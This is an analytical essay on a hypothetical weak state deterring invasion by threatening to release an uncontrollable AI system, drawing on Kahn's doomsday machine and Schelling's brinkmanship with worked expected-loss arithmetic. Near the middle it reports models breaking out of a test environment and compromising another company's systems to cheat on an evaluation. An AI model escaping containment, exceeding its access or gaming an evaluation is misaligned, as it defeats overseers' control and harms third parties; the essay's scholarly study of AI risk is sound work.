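# Threatening to release uncontrollable AI as a deterrent

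## What the threat is and how deterrence works

A threat to release uncontrollable AI is a hypothetical form of deterrence, which means preventing an act by making whoever is considering it expect to lose more than they would gain. A state that fears attack warns that, if attacked, it will release an AI system that nobody, including the state itself, can then direct or recall. The state claims that the consequences would be bad enough for the attacker to make attacking a mistake, whatever they were for everyone else, but it does not claim that the system would fight on its side.

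The idea comes from Cold War nuclear strategy. Herman Kahn, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, imagined a doomsday machine that would kill all human life if an enemy crossed a set line. Thomas Schelling, an economist who wrote on bargaining and war, argued that a state can believably threaten to create a risk of disaster even when nobody would believe it would cause the disaster on purpose. Both were writing about nuclear weapons, and most of what can be said about the AI case is inferred from their work.

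In a hypothetical case, a weak state, W, fears an invasion by a stronger state, S. W has no nuclear weapons, or so few that S could destroy them in the first hours of a war. It has a very capable AI system, which it keeps tightly contained because its engineers doubt they could control it outside. W tells S that an attack will lead to the system's release, after which neither government will be able to do anything about it. S has to decide whether to attack anyway.

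### Denial, punishment and compellence

In *Understanding Deterrence*, the RAND analyst Mazarr (2021) describes two basic ways to deter an attack. Deterrence by denial makes the attack unlikely to succeed, for instance by putting enough troops in its path. Deterrence by punishment leaves the attack feasible but threatens a penalty for it, such as nuclear escalation or severe sanctions. W's threat is only deterrence by punishment, because W does not expect the AI system to stop any of the attacking forces.

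That already puts W in a weaker position. Mazarr reports that most of the classic studies rate denial as more reliable than punishment, because troops on the ground are visible, while an aggressor can always persuade itself that the defender won't carry out the punishment. According to The American Interest's *The Case for Deterrence by Denial* (2015), small states have tended to favour denial, which requires enough lethal force near the likely point of attack to make victory impossible or difficult. W doesn't need to be able to win. NATO faced much larger Soviet armies for most of the Cold War, and its forces deterred partly by ruling out a quick, easy conquest. So if W can make an invasion slow and bloody, it has a better option than threatening to release an AI. The AI threat is of interest only for a state that cannot do that.

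W's threat is deterrence because it is meant to keep S from doing something. If W instead threatened to release the system unless S withdrew from an island it took last year, that would be compellence, a threat meant to make the other side act. *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* (Lonergan, 2025) distinguishes the two by the status quo, which deterrence tries to uphold and compellence tries to change. W could use the same AI system to back either kind of demand, and S cannot know that W will stop at deterrence.

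Deterrence also contains a promise. As Lonergan summarises Schelling, the adversary must believe that it will escape punishment if it complies. If W starts using its AI system to back demands, it weakens that belief and gives S less reason to hold back. It is also hard to tell whether deterrence has worked. An Atlantic Council analysis points out that a state that gives way to coercion does so in public, whereas a state that never attacks may never have meant to. If W made its threat and S did not attack for twenty years, nobody could be sure that the threat was the reason.

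*The Nature and Feasibility of War and Deterrence* (Kahn, 1960) distinguishes three kinds of deterrence. The first deters a direct attack on one's country, the second uses strategic threats to deter acts that are very provocative but fall short of a direct attack, and the third uses limited countermeasures to make aggression unprofitable. W's threat could plausibly belong only to the first kind, because S knows that nobody would risk an uncontrollable AI system over a lesser dispute, such as one about fishing rights.

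### What makes a threat work

Credibility is how likely S thinks it is that W would carry out the threat. Mazarr stresses that deterrence depends on what the aggressor believes about the defender's capability and will, whatever the facts are. A threat must also be severe enough to change the other side's behavior, and an analysis from the Modern War Institute at West Point uses the eve of Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine to show how a threat can meet only one of these requirements. War over Ukraine would probably have left NATO worse off even if it won, which made any threat to fight hard to believe. Russia's ultimatum to NATO was believable but did not threaten enough harm to work, because an invasion would leave the alliance no worse off than conceding would. W's position is a more extreme version of NATO's. A release might hurt S more than anything else W could do, but W would have very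 strong reasons not to go through with it.

A little arithmetic shows why a weak state might find the idea attractive all the same. Call S's expected gain from attacking G, the harm that a release would do to S H, and the probability S puts on a release following an attack p. Ignoring the other costs of war, punishment deters when

p × H > G.

If S values the conquest at 10 and would lose 1,000 in a release, the threat deters S when S believes the chance of release exceeds 1 per cent. If H is large enough, W's threat can work with very little credibility.

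But the system might also get out when nobody has attacked. Call that chance, over the same period, a, the accident risk. S bears it whether or not it attacks, so it drops out of the comparison, and the condition becomes

(p − a) × H > G.

Suppose p is 3 per cent and a is 2.5 per cent. The attack then adds half a percentage point of risk, an expected loss of 5 for S against a gain of 10, so S attacks. W has built something very dangerous that gives it no protection. Schelling, quoted by Mazarr, made the general point that the pain in a threat must "appear contingent on their behaviour", meaning the behaviour of the threatened party.

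The formula assumes that S is more rational than real leaders often are. Leaders who think they face ruin if they hold back will accept terrible odds, as Japan's did in 1941. Mazarr counts the aggressor's motivation among the three main conditions for successful deterrence, along with the clarity of the threat and belief in the defender's capability and will. He also warns that forces meant to deter can convince the other side that it must strike. An AI system that frightens S might likewise convince it to attack.

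### The missing second strike

Nuclear states typically deter a stronger enemy by keeping a force that can absorb the first blow and still retaliate. W has no such force. *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (Wohlstetter, 1958) argued that deterrence requires this "capability to strike second", at a time when many commentators assumed that both sides' possession of nuclear weapons made war unthinkable. A journalist had claimed that ten American hydrogen bombs on ten obsolete bombers would deter a Soviet Union with ten thousand missiles. Wohlstetter replied that even if the bombers were dispersed to ten heavily sheltered sites, each would have about a one-in-a-million chance of surviving the attack directed at it.

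On his account, such a force must clear six hurdles. It must run stably in peacetime at a bearable cost, including false alarms and accidents; survive the attack; make and communicate the decision to retaliate; reach enemy territory; get through the defences there; and destroy the target despite shelters and evacuation. He noted that some systems clear one hurdle only at a prohibitive cost. Since the 1970s strategists have worried more about the third hurdle, making and communicating the decision to retaliate. An enemy might kill the people who command the missiles instead of attacking the missiles, hoping to leave the state "brainless and paralysed", as the historian Freedman puts it in *The Evolution of Deterrence Strategy and Research* (2021).

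Releasing an AI appeals to W because it could remove three of these six hurdles. If the system really could spread and act on its own, W would need no bombers or missiles, and S's air defences would not matter.

The other three hurdles remain. W's system has to survive the first strike, but advanced AI runs in data centres, which are buildings that need a great deal of power. Lonergan lists data centres and energy supplies among the things a rival could hold at risk. Someone or something still has to decide to release the AI and transmit that decision. The peacetime hurdle is probably higher than it is for nuclear weapons, because a warhead in a bunker does nothing by itself, while W's threat assumes that its AI system might act on its own. W could therefore have a frightening AI system and still be unable to launch a second strike.

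### Why it is not an ordinary weapon

Uncontrollable AI here means a system that no one can reliably control once it is released, and that may harm its releaser as much as the enemy. A state that fires missiles, by contrast, can choose their targets, hold some back, stop if the enemy sues for peace, and avoid hitting its own cities.

W cannot aim an uncontrollable AI, so the harm would fall on neutral countries and W's friends as well as on S. That gives third parties a grievance against W from the day it announces the threat. W also cannot stop the AI once it is released. Much of the value of punishment lies in being able to end it. For example, a state that has fired a few missiles can offer to fire no more if the invader withdraws. After a release, W has nothing left to offer, so S gains nothing by pulling back and might as well finish the war. A release would also endanger W's own people,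 including the survivors that even a defeated state usually has, who hope to outlast the occupation.

Once the system was released, nobody could deter it either. The political scientist Seva Gunitsky argues in *We're all going to die?* (2026) that nuclear deterrence works because each country has cities and people that an enemy can destroy. An AI system has no territory, population or industry to lose. Its operators might threaten to switch it off, but that would deter it only if it expected the punishment and valued its own continuation, and Gunitsky doubts both.

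### Three forms of the threat

W could mean several different things by its warning, and they fail in different ways.

In the simplest version, a leader orders the release after the attack. The leader has to survive, be able to reach whoever holds the system, and still want to release it, even though the threat has already failed and a release would mainly add to the suffering of W's own people. S may well bet that the leader will reconsider.

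W could try to rule out second thoughts with an automatic trigger, which would release the system when sensors or a fixed rule register an attack, whether or not a leader is alive to decide. The nearest real parallel is North Korea's law on nuclear weapons. According to IBTimes UK's *Launch to Whom?* (2026), South Korea's intelligence service told officials in Seoul that the North had revised this law in March to require a strike "automatically and immediately" if hostile attacks endanger the command system of its nuclear forces. ARY News' *North Korea amends law to launch Nukes if Leader attacked* (2026), an AFP report, connects the change with the attacks on Iran's leadership. Andrei Lankov, a specialist on North Korea at Kookmin University in Seoul, told IBTimes UK that the leaders in Pyongyang "must now be terrified" by how efficiently the United States and Israel had killed their Iranian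 counterparts. Like W, North Korea is a weaker state threatening retaliation that would not wait for its leader, but the reports describe a legal clause and launch procedures, and do not establish that a machine would make the decision.

Lonergan argues that handing decisions to AI may make a threat more credible, provided the state can signal that it has done so, while undermining any assurance that it could still call off the punishment. She is writing about military AI in general, but her argument applies fully to W's trigger. S might stay inside its borders and still suffer a release because a sensor misread a military exercise.

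In the remaining version, W loosens the containment around its system during a crisis, without ordering a release or setting an automatic trigger. The chance of an escape then rises for as long as the confrontation lasts, and W tells S that it will tighten the containment again when S withdraws its troops. Schelling called this a threat that leaves something to chance. S may find it easier to believe that W would tolerate a growing risk of catastrophe than that W would choose one. But W and S both start running that risk before anyone has attacked. Strategists distinguish general deterrence, the standing effort to prevent attack over many years, from immediate deterrence in a crisis. A leader's promise or an automatic trigger could serve for general deterrence, but loosening containment makes sense only for immediate deterrence.

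### How far the idea has got

In news coverage up to early December 2026, no state or official makes this threat or discusses it as an option for their own country. A government could have raised it in private without outsiders knowing. In public, officials who mention AI escaping control do so as a warning. Blaise Metreweli, the head of Britain's foreign intelligence service, told the Doha Forum that "a model released anywhere can pose a risk everywhere", in a speech covered by CBS News' *British spy chief warns of AI risks, calls for global agreement* (2026). She was asking for a global agreement, but W would say much the same thing to frighten S.

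Dmitry Medvedev, the deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, has often made nuclear threats, but when he talks about AI he describes its dangers rather than threatening to release it. In a March 2026 column, summarised in Kommersant's *Медведев написал колонку про игнорирование Западом исходящих от ИИ угроз*, he listed AI slipping out of control among the dangers on which humanity will have to reach agreement. By September, according to Argumenty i Fakty's *Медведев назвал туманной перспективу гибели человечества от ИИ*, he was calling human extinction by AI a hazy prospect and worrying about mid-air collisions, wrecked nuclear plants and the lawsuits that would follow.

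Scholars and commentators have come close to the idea without taking it up. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which states deter a rival's bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage its AI projects. MAIM's threats are aimed at AI projects, whereas W uses AI as the threat. Kluth's *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors* (2026) applies Schelling's image of two enemies holding matches in a room full of gasoline to the races between AI companies and between the United States and China, where the danger is a by-product of competition. Gunitsky says that almost nobody in his field is asking how a threat to the whole species affects world politics. One commenter on his essay, a former risk manager now writing a doctorate in economics, thought a deliberate "unleash" of AI was more likely than a purely rogue system. But the commenter had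 in mind states that would want to deny responsibility, whereas a deterrent only works if its owner claims it.

It is disputed whether any state could build what W claims to have. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on an advisory council on frontier risks at OpenAI, dismissed AI doomsday scenarios as "sci-fi" in the Los Angeles Times' *How AI could put humanity at risk* (2026). A commentary published by RUSI, a British defence institute, notes warnings from AI scientists and company heads that a fully developed superintelligence would threaten humanity's existence. In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of a closed test environment and compromised the systems of another company, Hugging Face, to cheat on an evaluation. Those models were far from being a system nobody can stop, but the incident makes W's claim harder to dismiss, and W only needs S to think that the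 claim might be true.

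## Kahn's view: the strongest deterrent, and an unacceptable one

Kahn invented the doomsday machine partly to satirise strategists who judged a deterrent only by how certain and how terrible the punishment would be. He argued that the machine was ideal by that standard, yet hardly anyone who heard about it wanted it, and he did not want anyone to build it. W's threat rests on the same way of judging deterrents, so Kahn's reasons for rejecting the machine may count against W too.

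Kahn made the argument in chapter IV of *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), part of which Air Force Magazine reprinted as *Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine* (2014). He made the same argument in *The Arms Race and Some of Its Hazards* (1960), published in the journal *Daedalus*. The book made him notorious. The film *Dr. Strangelove* parodied the doomsday machine, and The New York Review of Books recalled a critic who had asked in outrage whether Herman Kahn really existed.

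### Three imaginary machines

Kahn asked his reader to imagine that the United States could spend about $10 billion on a device that did nothing except kill everyone on earth. It sits deep underground, perhaps thousands of feet down, and a computer controls it, using signals from hundreds of sensors across the country. If, say, five nuclear bombs explode over the United States, the computer sets the device off without anyone giving an order. Leaving aside coding errors, which he considered an important technical matter, Kahn called this the "ideal" deterrent against a direct attack. The device would also kill Khrushchev himself, whereas most deterrents threaten a population and may spare the people who decide on war.

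Kahn then extended the idea to lesser provocations. In the Doomsday-in-a-Hurry Machine, the computer receives enough information to follow world affairs, and the United States publishes a "Soviet Criminal Code" listing everything the Soviet Union may not do. If the computer detects a violation, it blows up the world. In theory, this deters every provocation, and the United States can stop thinking about defence.

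Kahn's first objection was that the Soviet Union would rush to build its own machine and publish its own code. The first paragraph of each code would probably forbid the other side from having a doomsday machine. If both machines were running, each computer would detect the other side's violation and trigger the end of the world. Each government would therefore have a strong reason to publish first and dare the other to go ahead.

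Kahn thought winning that race would not be enough, because it would be impossible to draw a useful, unambiguous line around most small provocations and difficult to draw one even around large ones. The first time the two sides interpreted a rule differently, everyone would die.

W would run into both problems. Five nuclear explosions are a fairly clear trigger, but W fears an invasion, and it would have to decide whether a blockade, a cyberattack or the killing of its leader counts as one. Its first rule would also have to protect the AI system, because S could otherwise remove the threat by destroying the data centre. S's first rule would probably be that no state may hold the world hostage in this way. So W would have to treat an attack on the system as a trigger, even though that is the step S is most likely to consider in response to the threat.

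In Kahn's remaining device, the Homicide Pact Machine (he called it the Suicide Pact Machine in *Daedalus*), each side stands ready to destroy the other's society and neither buys any effective defences, so if deterrence fails both populations die automatically. Kahn believed this had come very close to being official American policy. He thought it had many of the doomsday machine's drawbacks in a milder form, but one advantage, that nobody would be "killed with his own equipment". He wrote that intellectuals might see no difference, but policymakers preferred being killed by the other side. W's threat lacks that advantage, because if W's people die in a release, W's own system will have killed them.

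### The six qualities

Kahn wanted a deterrent to be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, non-accident-prone and controllable. He thought doomsday machines would probably beat any current or proposed weapon on everything except control.

Kahn thought the machine would be as frightening as anything anyone could devise. It would be inexorable. The enemy could do nothing to avert the punishment, partly because the electromagnetic signal that triggers the machine travels faster than the shock wave that might destroy it. It would also be simple enough for people to believe it would work, while a missile force needs many complicated parts to work together in the chaos after an attack. No human being would be in a position to take pity or give in to threats. The machine would be persuasive because even a simple-minded enemy would understand it, and it would probably cost little compared with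 what the United States was already spending on weapons.

Kahn thought the machine would be less likely to go off by accident than Polaris submarines, Minuteman missiles or bombers on airborne alert, because it would have very few buttons and engineers could see in advance where trouble might arise. But he still thought the risk would be too high to accept, since a single accident would kill everybody.

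Kahn rejected the machine because nobody could control it. It might maximize the chance that deterrence works, but planners must also consider failure, which in this case "kills too many people and kills them too automatically". Giving the button to a leader instead of a computer would not help enough. He did not believe the United States or NATO would spend billions of dollars to give a few individuals that power over the whole world.

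Kahn then asked how many deaths would be acceptable if three billion, the world's population at the time, were too many. The United States and NATO, he wrote, would reluctantly contemplate one or two hundred million immediate deaths if deterrence failed, partly because they thought failure a remote possibility. They would not buy a system that could kill one or two billion, even if it deterred better. To illustrate with invented failure rates, suppose an ordinary nuclear deterrent has a 1 per cent chance of failing over some period and a failure kills 200 million people. The expected toll is 2 million. A doomsday machine that would kill all three billion people but failed only a tenth as often would have an expected toll of 3 million. It would therefore be the worse choice despite being ten times as reliable, even without counting the generations who would never be born.

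Kahn claimed that most decision makers, if forced to choose between surrender, a large risk of surprise attack and a doomsday machine, would choose one of the first two. He based this on two years of briefings. He had feared that some overenthusiastic colonel would issue an official requirement for the device, but senior officers thought it looked unprofessional and senior civilians liked it even less. The exceptions were some intellectuals, especially scientists and engineers, who he thought were fixated on making deterrence as effective as possible. This evidence is anecdotal and comes from officials of a superpower that was not losing a war.

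A compendium of Kahn's work, *Herman Kahn* (Wohlstetter, 2010), includes a similar result. Most people preferred a system that was secure against accidents but could be defeated by a clever attack over one that no enemy could destroy but that carried a 1 per cent risk of accidental war. (This is John Wohlstetter, not Albert, who wrote on the balance of terror.)

### An AI release on the same scale

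The scores for W's threat in the table below are inferences from Kahn's criteria. "Worse" means worse than his imaginary machine, and "disputed" means the score depends on facts about AI that informed people dispute.

| Quality | Kahn's machine | W's AI release |
|---|---|---|
| Frightening | Kills everyone, including the enemy's leaders | Disputed. The worst case is as bad, but nobody has seen such a release, and estimates of the harm run from serious disruption to extinction. |
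| Inexorable | Buried, automatic and simple | Worse before release, because S can bomb the data centres or cut off their power. Disputed afterwards, because copies might spread beyond anyone's reach or might fail to run anywhere else. |
| Persuasive | Even a simple-minded enemy understands it | Worse. S has to accept several claims about what the system can do, and W cannot prove them without a release. |
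| Cheap | About $10 billion for a device with no other use | Disputed. An advanced system may cost a great deal, but W may already have one for other purposes and pay little extra to make the threat. |
| Non-accident-prone | Few buttons, and inert until the trigger fires | Worse. The system may act in peacetime, and its engineers cannot list everything that might go wrong. |
| Controllable | Unacceptable, because nobody can stop or limit the killing | Worse before release, because W doubts its own ability to hold the system. Disputed afterwards, because survivors might be able to contain it. |

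The disputed scores for fright and control both depend on how much harm a release would do. If a release would kill everyone, W's threat is as frightening as Kahn's machine, and its failure is just as unacceptable. If it would wreck computer networks for a few years, a failure is survivable, but S may decide that the conquest is worth it. The owner of an ordinary nuclear force can largely choose how much harm it does, but W can't choose how much harm a release would do and doesn't know how much to expect.

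Kahn wrote that the certainty of a small punishment might deter a criminal better, but that "a small risk of utter destruction" may deter nations better than the certainty of lesser damage. This fits W's calculation, but only if S believes that the harm would be very large.

Kahn imagined that a blackmailer could show it was serious by starting a process that only it could reverse, such as cooling the earth by five degrees a year. The damage would build up gradually, so other states would see that the threat was real without the blackmailer having committed suicide. W cannot do this, because it cannot reverse a release. Any demonstration that was safe to run would show S a system that W can control, not the uncontrollable one it claims to have.

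W's system scores worse on accidents than Kahn's machine because it is itself active. In Kahn's machine the explosive is inert and separate from the sensors and computer, so engineers can work on making the trigger safer without touching the explosive. W needs containment that holds against both the system inside and S's spies and missiles outside, and that W can open on demand.

The low cost of an AI threat would help W but should worry everyone else. Kahn was reassured by the price of his machine, because a $10 billion project with no other use would have to survive "a searching budgetary and operational scrutiny", and he was sure that it couldn't. But W's parliament or generals might approve an AI system for its economy, army or scientific research without discussing deterrence. A few people could then decide to turn it into a threat, and might need only one speech to do it.

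Kahn's discussion of how a deterrent looks to others also counts against W. He argued that a country must not seem too dangerous to itself, its allies, neutrals or even its enemies. Allies must believe that they could survive a war. Neutrals, he wrote, are perhaps two-thirds of the world's people, and they "do not feel it is their quarrel but feel it is their world". Enemies should not become so anxious that they prefer "a fearful end" to "an endless fear". W's threat would alarm all of these people at once, and weak states most need allies and sympathetic neutrals. Kahn added that enemies should not feel too safe either. Even an enemy who is reasonably sure that nobody would rationally use a terrible weapon cannot rule out its use by accident or in desperation. W's threat may deter mainly through that doubt.

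### Who would build one?

Kahn recognized moral and political objections to a doomsday machine, as well as the repugnance practical people feel for a device aimed at their own population. Apart from these, he thought the main reason the superpowers would not build one was that both were status quo powers. The United States already had so much, and the Soviet Union had a good deal and expected to get more without running excessive risks. He thought the same applied to other rich and "satisfied" countries, such as England.

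This is a plausible account of motive, but it covers only a state that decides to build such a machine. Daniel Ellsberg, who had worked on American nuclear war plans, recalled that Kahn was sure in 1961 that neither superpower had built one or would. Ellsberg came to believe that their ordinary arsenals already amounted to one, because smoke from burning cities could block enough sunlight to starve most of the world. The physicist Edward Teller told him in 1982 that the weapons could not kill more than a quarter of the earth's population. If Ellsberg is right, two satisfied powers acquired much of the destructive power of Kahn's machine without ever choosing to, although their leaders could still decide whether to fire. Kahn had doubted that any nation would build one inadvertently, partly because it was so hard to do and partly because people were now discussing the danger. Uncontrollable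 AI seems at least as likely to be built by accident as on purpose. A company or laboratory could produce it while trying to build something useful, and its government could discover the strategic possibilities later.

The cost was also less reassuring than Kahn suggested. In a reply to him in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, which Time magazine summarised, the physicist W. H. Clark pointed out that the expensive part of a hydrogen bomb is the fission detonator, and that a single detonator can set off any amount of comparatively cheap fusion fuel. Beyond the first ten megatons, extra explosive power cost only about $5,000 a megaton. Clark estimated that about 50,000 megatons of bombs salted with cobalt, which becomes radioactive for a long time, would in theory be enough to kill everyone on earth. At his price the extra yield comes to roughly $250 million, a fortieth of Kahn's figure.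 Clark thought that some people would survive even this in deep shelters, and that complete extermination would take a major effort by a great power. Lesser states would be limited to "destroying most people and making the rest miserable".

By Clark's estimate, medium-sized countries with enough fission material could have afforded something close to a doomsday machine in the early 1960s, and no such country is known to have built one. That is some evidence that states dislike the idea for reasons other than price. But a country with the material for Clark's bombs could also make ordinary nuclear weapons, which it can aim and hold back. W has no such alternative, so this is weaker evidence about W.

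Kahn wrote that in the long run the most important question might be whether "a determined non-status quo nation" would build a doomsday machine. He was thinking of a country like Germany in 1933, rich and technically able but "desperate or ambitious enough to gamble all". He also worried about countries that would grow rich in total while their people stayed poor, and he named China as the outstanding possibility for the next decade or two. Fifty years later, Wohlstetter judged that China had turned out better than Kahn feared and that Iran, Pakistan and North Korea fitted the description instead. Pakistan and North Korea built ordinary nuclear weapons rather than doomsday machines.

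Kahn's main worry about such a state was that it would use the machine as a shelter. Safe from attack, it could be as aggressive as it liked towards its neighbours, and could threaten to destroy two or three major cities of anyone who interfered. He thought it unlikely, though not impossible, that the state would threaten to end the world unless it got its way. W says that it only wants S to leave it alone, but once S can't attack, W's smaller neighbours have to wonder what W will do next. Kahn also thought that the United States would probably go to desperate measures rather than give in to Soviet blackmail with a doomsday machine, which suggests that S might try sabotage.

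A threat of this kind also gives S a pretext to attack W. Kahn (1962), in *Some Problems in the Near Future*, observed that a great power can almost never make a small country look dangerous enough to justify an attack. But once the small country has nuclear weapons, the great power can arrange or fake a missile launch, blame the small country and disarm it by force, and many onlookers will applaud. An AI escape might be easier to fake than a missile launch, because a missile has a visible launch site, while investigators might struggle to trace software to its source. If W had already threatened to release such a system, few governments would believe its denials.

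### A state facing defeat

Kahn's claim that leaders would rather surrender than buy a doomsday machine is hard to reconcile with an illustration from the 2023 literature on AI risk. In it, military leaders estimate that giving their weapons more autonomy would bring a 10 per cent chance of losing control of superhuman AI, which could mean human extinction, and that holding back would bring a 99 per cent chance of losing a war. If they see the war as a struggle for survival, they may rationally accept the 10 per cent risk.

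Whether they should depends on how much worse extinction is than defeat. Call the cost of defeat L and the cost of extinction E. If taking the gamble makes victory certain as long as nothing goes wrong, it is the better choice when

0.10 × E < 0.99 × L,

which means when extinction is less than about ten times as bad as defeat. If the gamble still leaves an even chance of losing the war, the figure drops to about five times. Most citizens of a defeated country survive, and for them extinction is surely far more than ten times as bad. A dictator who expects to hang may see little difference between the two. The illustration describes such leaders better than it describes nations, and a dictator's calculation may well be the one that decides what W does.

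Kahn accepted part of this. He could easily imagine a crisis in which a country "might desperately wish it had procured such a machine". He thought this wouldn't matter, because designing and building one would take so long that the crisis would be over before the project got under way. He also thought a country was less likely to keep a standby capability, to be connected at the last moment, than a permanent one. But an advanced AI system that a state already owns is a standby capability. In a crisis, W would only have to threaten to open the containment around a system it had built years earlier for another purpose. This is probably where Kahn's reassurances fit the AI case worst.

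But the 10 per cent gamble concerns a step that might win the war, or at least prevent it. W is in that position before S attacks, when making the threat could save W. After S attacks, W already faces defeat, and a release only adds a chance that everyone dies. That makes release the worse choice whatever the ratio of E to L, unless W's leaders want revenge or think that S will still stop. Kahn thought that most people put survival ahead of revenge, and that a nation "does not destroy itself in cold blood".

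Kahn knew that threats in general can be rational to make but irrational to carry out. He called the use of such threats the "rationality of irrationality" and illustrated it with the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses. It can make sense for a driver to commit irrevocably to going straight, but not to go straight once the other driver has failed to swerve. Kahn's machine avoids this problem because a computer triggers it and nobody can reconsider. W could also use an automatic trigger, but its threat would then have the feature that led Kahn to call his machine unacceptable.

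## Schelling's view: a risk nobody fully controls can be believed

Kahn's machine kept a government from backing out of its threat by taking the decision away from people. Schelling's solution was to threaten only a risk of catastrophe. A government that would never choose a catastrophe may still do things that make one more likely, and its rival can watch it doing them. Schelling made this argument in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) and returned to it in *Arms and Influence* (1966). This argument is probably the best reason to take W's threat seriously.

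### From a promise to a shared risk

Schelling began by explaining why vague threats usually fail. If W tells S that it may release its AI system after an attack, it admits that it may not, and that the decision is still its own. S will then expect W to choose survival. If S attacks and W does nothing, W confirms that expectation.

Schelling thought a threat that something "may" happen could work when the threatener does not fully control what happens. Suppose two people are in a rowing boat, and one threatens to capsize it and drown them both unless the other rows. The other has no reason to believe this. But if the first person starts rocking the boat, it could capsize whether or not anyone wants it to, so the other has a reason to row. Schelling pointed out that a state cannot raise the risk of war by announcing that it was 2 per cent ready for one yesterday and is 7 per cent ready today.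 It has to do something that leaves everyone a little less sure of keeping control.

Schelling's best-known image is of two climbers roped together on a curved slope that gets steeper further down. Each step down makes a slip more likely, nobody knows by how much, and whoever slips drags the other along. Brinkmanship means going some way down the slope so that the other climber gives in first. People tend to picture the brink of war instead as the edge of a cliff, where a climber can stand safely and decide whether to jump. A threat to jump would not convince the other climber, who knows that his companion wants to live.

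In the purest version, a state sets up a little black box containing a roulette wheel that spins once a day. If a certain number comes up, the box starts a total war. The wheel keeps spinning until the enemy complies. The state cannot stop it, so it never has to claim that it would choose war.

Schelling used the same idea to explain why NATO kept troops in Europe who might not have been able to stop a Soviet invasion. He saw them as a series of trip wires, each connected to a chance mechanism, so that the daily probability of a general war would rise as the invader crossed one after another. Many people thought of the troops instead as a single trip wire that would either set off a nuclear war or fail to. On Schelling's view, a small force can deter a large one that it has no prospect of beating, and W is in the position of the small force.

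A threat of this kind can also still deter after someone ignores it. Someone who survives one round of Russian roulette has no reason to think the next round is safer, so S could defy W once, come to no harm, and still have reason to fear a second crisis. A threat of certain punishment, by contrast, loses its value the first time it isn't carried out.

The threatener runs the risk too, so the threat works only if the threatener can create a small risk. Schelling imagined a driver whose hitchhiker pulls out a gun. The driver speeds up and threatens to kill them both unless the hitchhiker throws the gun out of the window. This can work because speeding is somewhat dangerous. If the car were perfectly safe below sixty and certain to crash at sixty, the driver would never reach sixty, and the hitchhiker would know it.

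### How much risk S must believe in

Suppose that S gains G from a successful attack and loses L in a catastrophe, and that q is the chance that an attack leads to a release. If S attacks, it gains G with probability 1 − q and loses L with probability q. If it stays at home, it gains and loses nothing. S is therefore deterred when

q × L > (1 − q) × G,

which rearranges to

q > G / (G + L).

With G = 1 and L = 100, q has to exceed 1/101, or about 1 per cent. Schelling derived the same expression for the smallest threat that works. The simpler condition given earlier, p × H > G, assumed that S would keep its conquest after a release, whereas here S loses it. When the loss is a hundred times the gain, the two conditions give almost the same threshold.

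As in the earlier condition, only the risk that the attack adds counts towards q.

The result depends only on the ratio of L to G. If S's leaders want the territory ten times as much, or think a release would do a tenth of the harm, q has to exceed about 9 per cent to deter them. Under the original numbers, S is deterred if it believes that something would go badly wrong more than once in a hundred times in a war around a dangerous AI system, even if it doesn't believe that W's leaders are suicidal. S would find that hard to rule out, but also hard to establish, because nobody has data that could distinguish a 1 per cent chance, at which S would not attack, from a 0.1 per cent chance, at which it would.

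### What the threat costs W

A small risk may deter S and still leave W worse off than if it had made no threat. Suppose that without the threat W has a 50% chance of being attacked over some period, and that it would lose 20 if attacked. Its expected loss is 0.5 × 20 = 10.

With the threat, the chance of an attack falls to 5 per cent, not zero, because threats can fail for reasons unrelated to their size. S might misunderstand the message, want the conquest far more than W supposed, or have lost control of its own commanders. If S does attack, there is a 5 per cent chance of a release, in which case W loses a further 100. W's average loss from an attack is now 20 + 0.05 × 100 = 25.

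W must also count the accident risk, called a earlier and h here. W's expected loss is then

h × 100 + (1 − h) × 0.05 × 25.

If h is 2 per cent, the expression comes to about 3.2, roughly a third of what W expected to lose without the threat. The threat no longer reduces W's expected loss once the expression reaches 10, at an accident risk of about 8.9 per cent.

These numbers are invented, and the answer is sensitive to them. Each row of the table after the first changes one assumption.

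| Assumption | Expected loss without the threat | Expected loss with it, if h is 2% | Accident risk at which it stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 10 | 3.2 | 8.9% |
| The threat only halves the chance of attack, to 25% | 10 | 8.1 | 4.0% |
| The chance of attack was 10% to begin with | 2 | 3.2 | 0.8% |
| A release costs W 1,000 instead of 100 | 10 | 23.4 | 0.7% |

A government that mistakes a 10 per cent chance of invasion for a 50 per cent chance would make the threat and end up worse off while believing it was safer. Governments that feel cornered are prone to that mistake. The last row shows another problem for W. A more destructive system makes S easier to deter, because L is larger, but it also lowers the accident risk W can accept. If a release would kill everybody, belief in even a tiny risk would deter S, but W must keep the accident risk smaller still.

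In the original example, accidents account for 2 of W's expected loss of 3.2. W would therefore like a system that is very unlikely to escape in peacetime but moderately likely to escape in a war. Schelling doubted that these two risks can always be set separately. A watchdog that reliably bites trespassers may also bite guests. He showed that if the accident risk is proportional to the risk that follows an attack, the best threat is one just large enough to deter, and in some cases no threat is worth making. W could cut q from 5 per cent to just above 1 per cent and still deter S. If that cut the accident risk in the same proportion, to 0.4 per cent, W's expected loss would fall to about 1.4. But this assumes that W's engineers can adjust the chance of an escape that precisely.

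Everyone else does much worse. The threat raises the chance of a catastrophe from zero to about 2.2 per cent, nearly all of it from accidents. The zero assumes that W would otherwise have no such system, or would keep it secure. If W would run the same risks anyway, only any additional risk comes from the threat. Suppose fifty countries with no part in the dispute would each lose 100 in a release. Together they bear an expected loss of about 112 so that W can save 6.8. Schelling's two climbers endanger only each other, but W also endangers bystanders without their consent.

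### Why an AI system might supply the risk

*AI Arms and Influence*, Payne's essay on military systems that can escalate a confrontation by themselves, argues that AI could serve as Schelling's roulette wheel. Payne imagines a "Universal Schelling Machine" whose owner cannot intervene after switching it on. Nobody can know whether the machine will escalate, because modern AI systems reach their decisions in ways that even their developers cannot fully trace. Payne thinks this uncertainty should make an enemy hesitate before provoking it.

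Schelling's argument also applies to W's system, in some ways better than it does to nuclear weapons. A government that wants its rival to fear an accidental nuclear war has to rely on the possibility of a false alarm or a panicking officer, and its own engineers work to prevent both. Nixon tried to create uncertainty by seeming erratic, which he called his "madman" theory, but W would not need to act mad. If its engineers really cannot predict what the system would do outside its containment, their ignorance is the source of the risk, and W can truthfully admit it.

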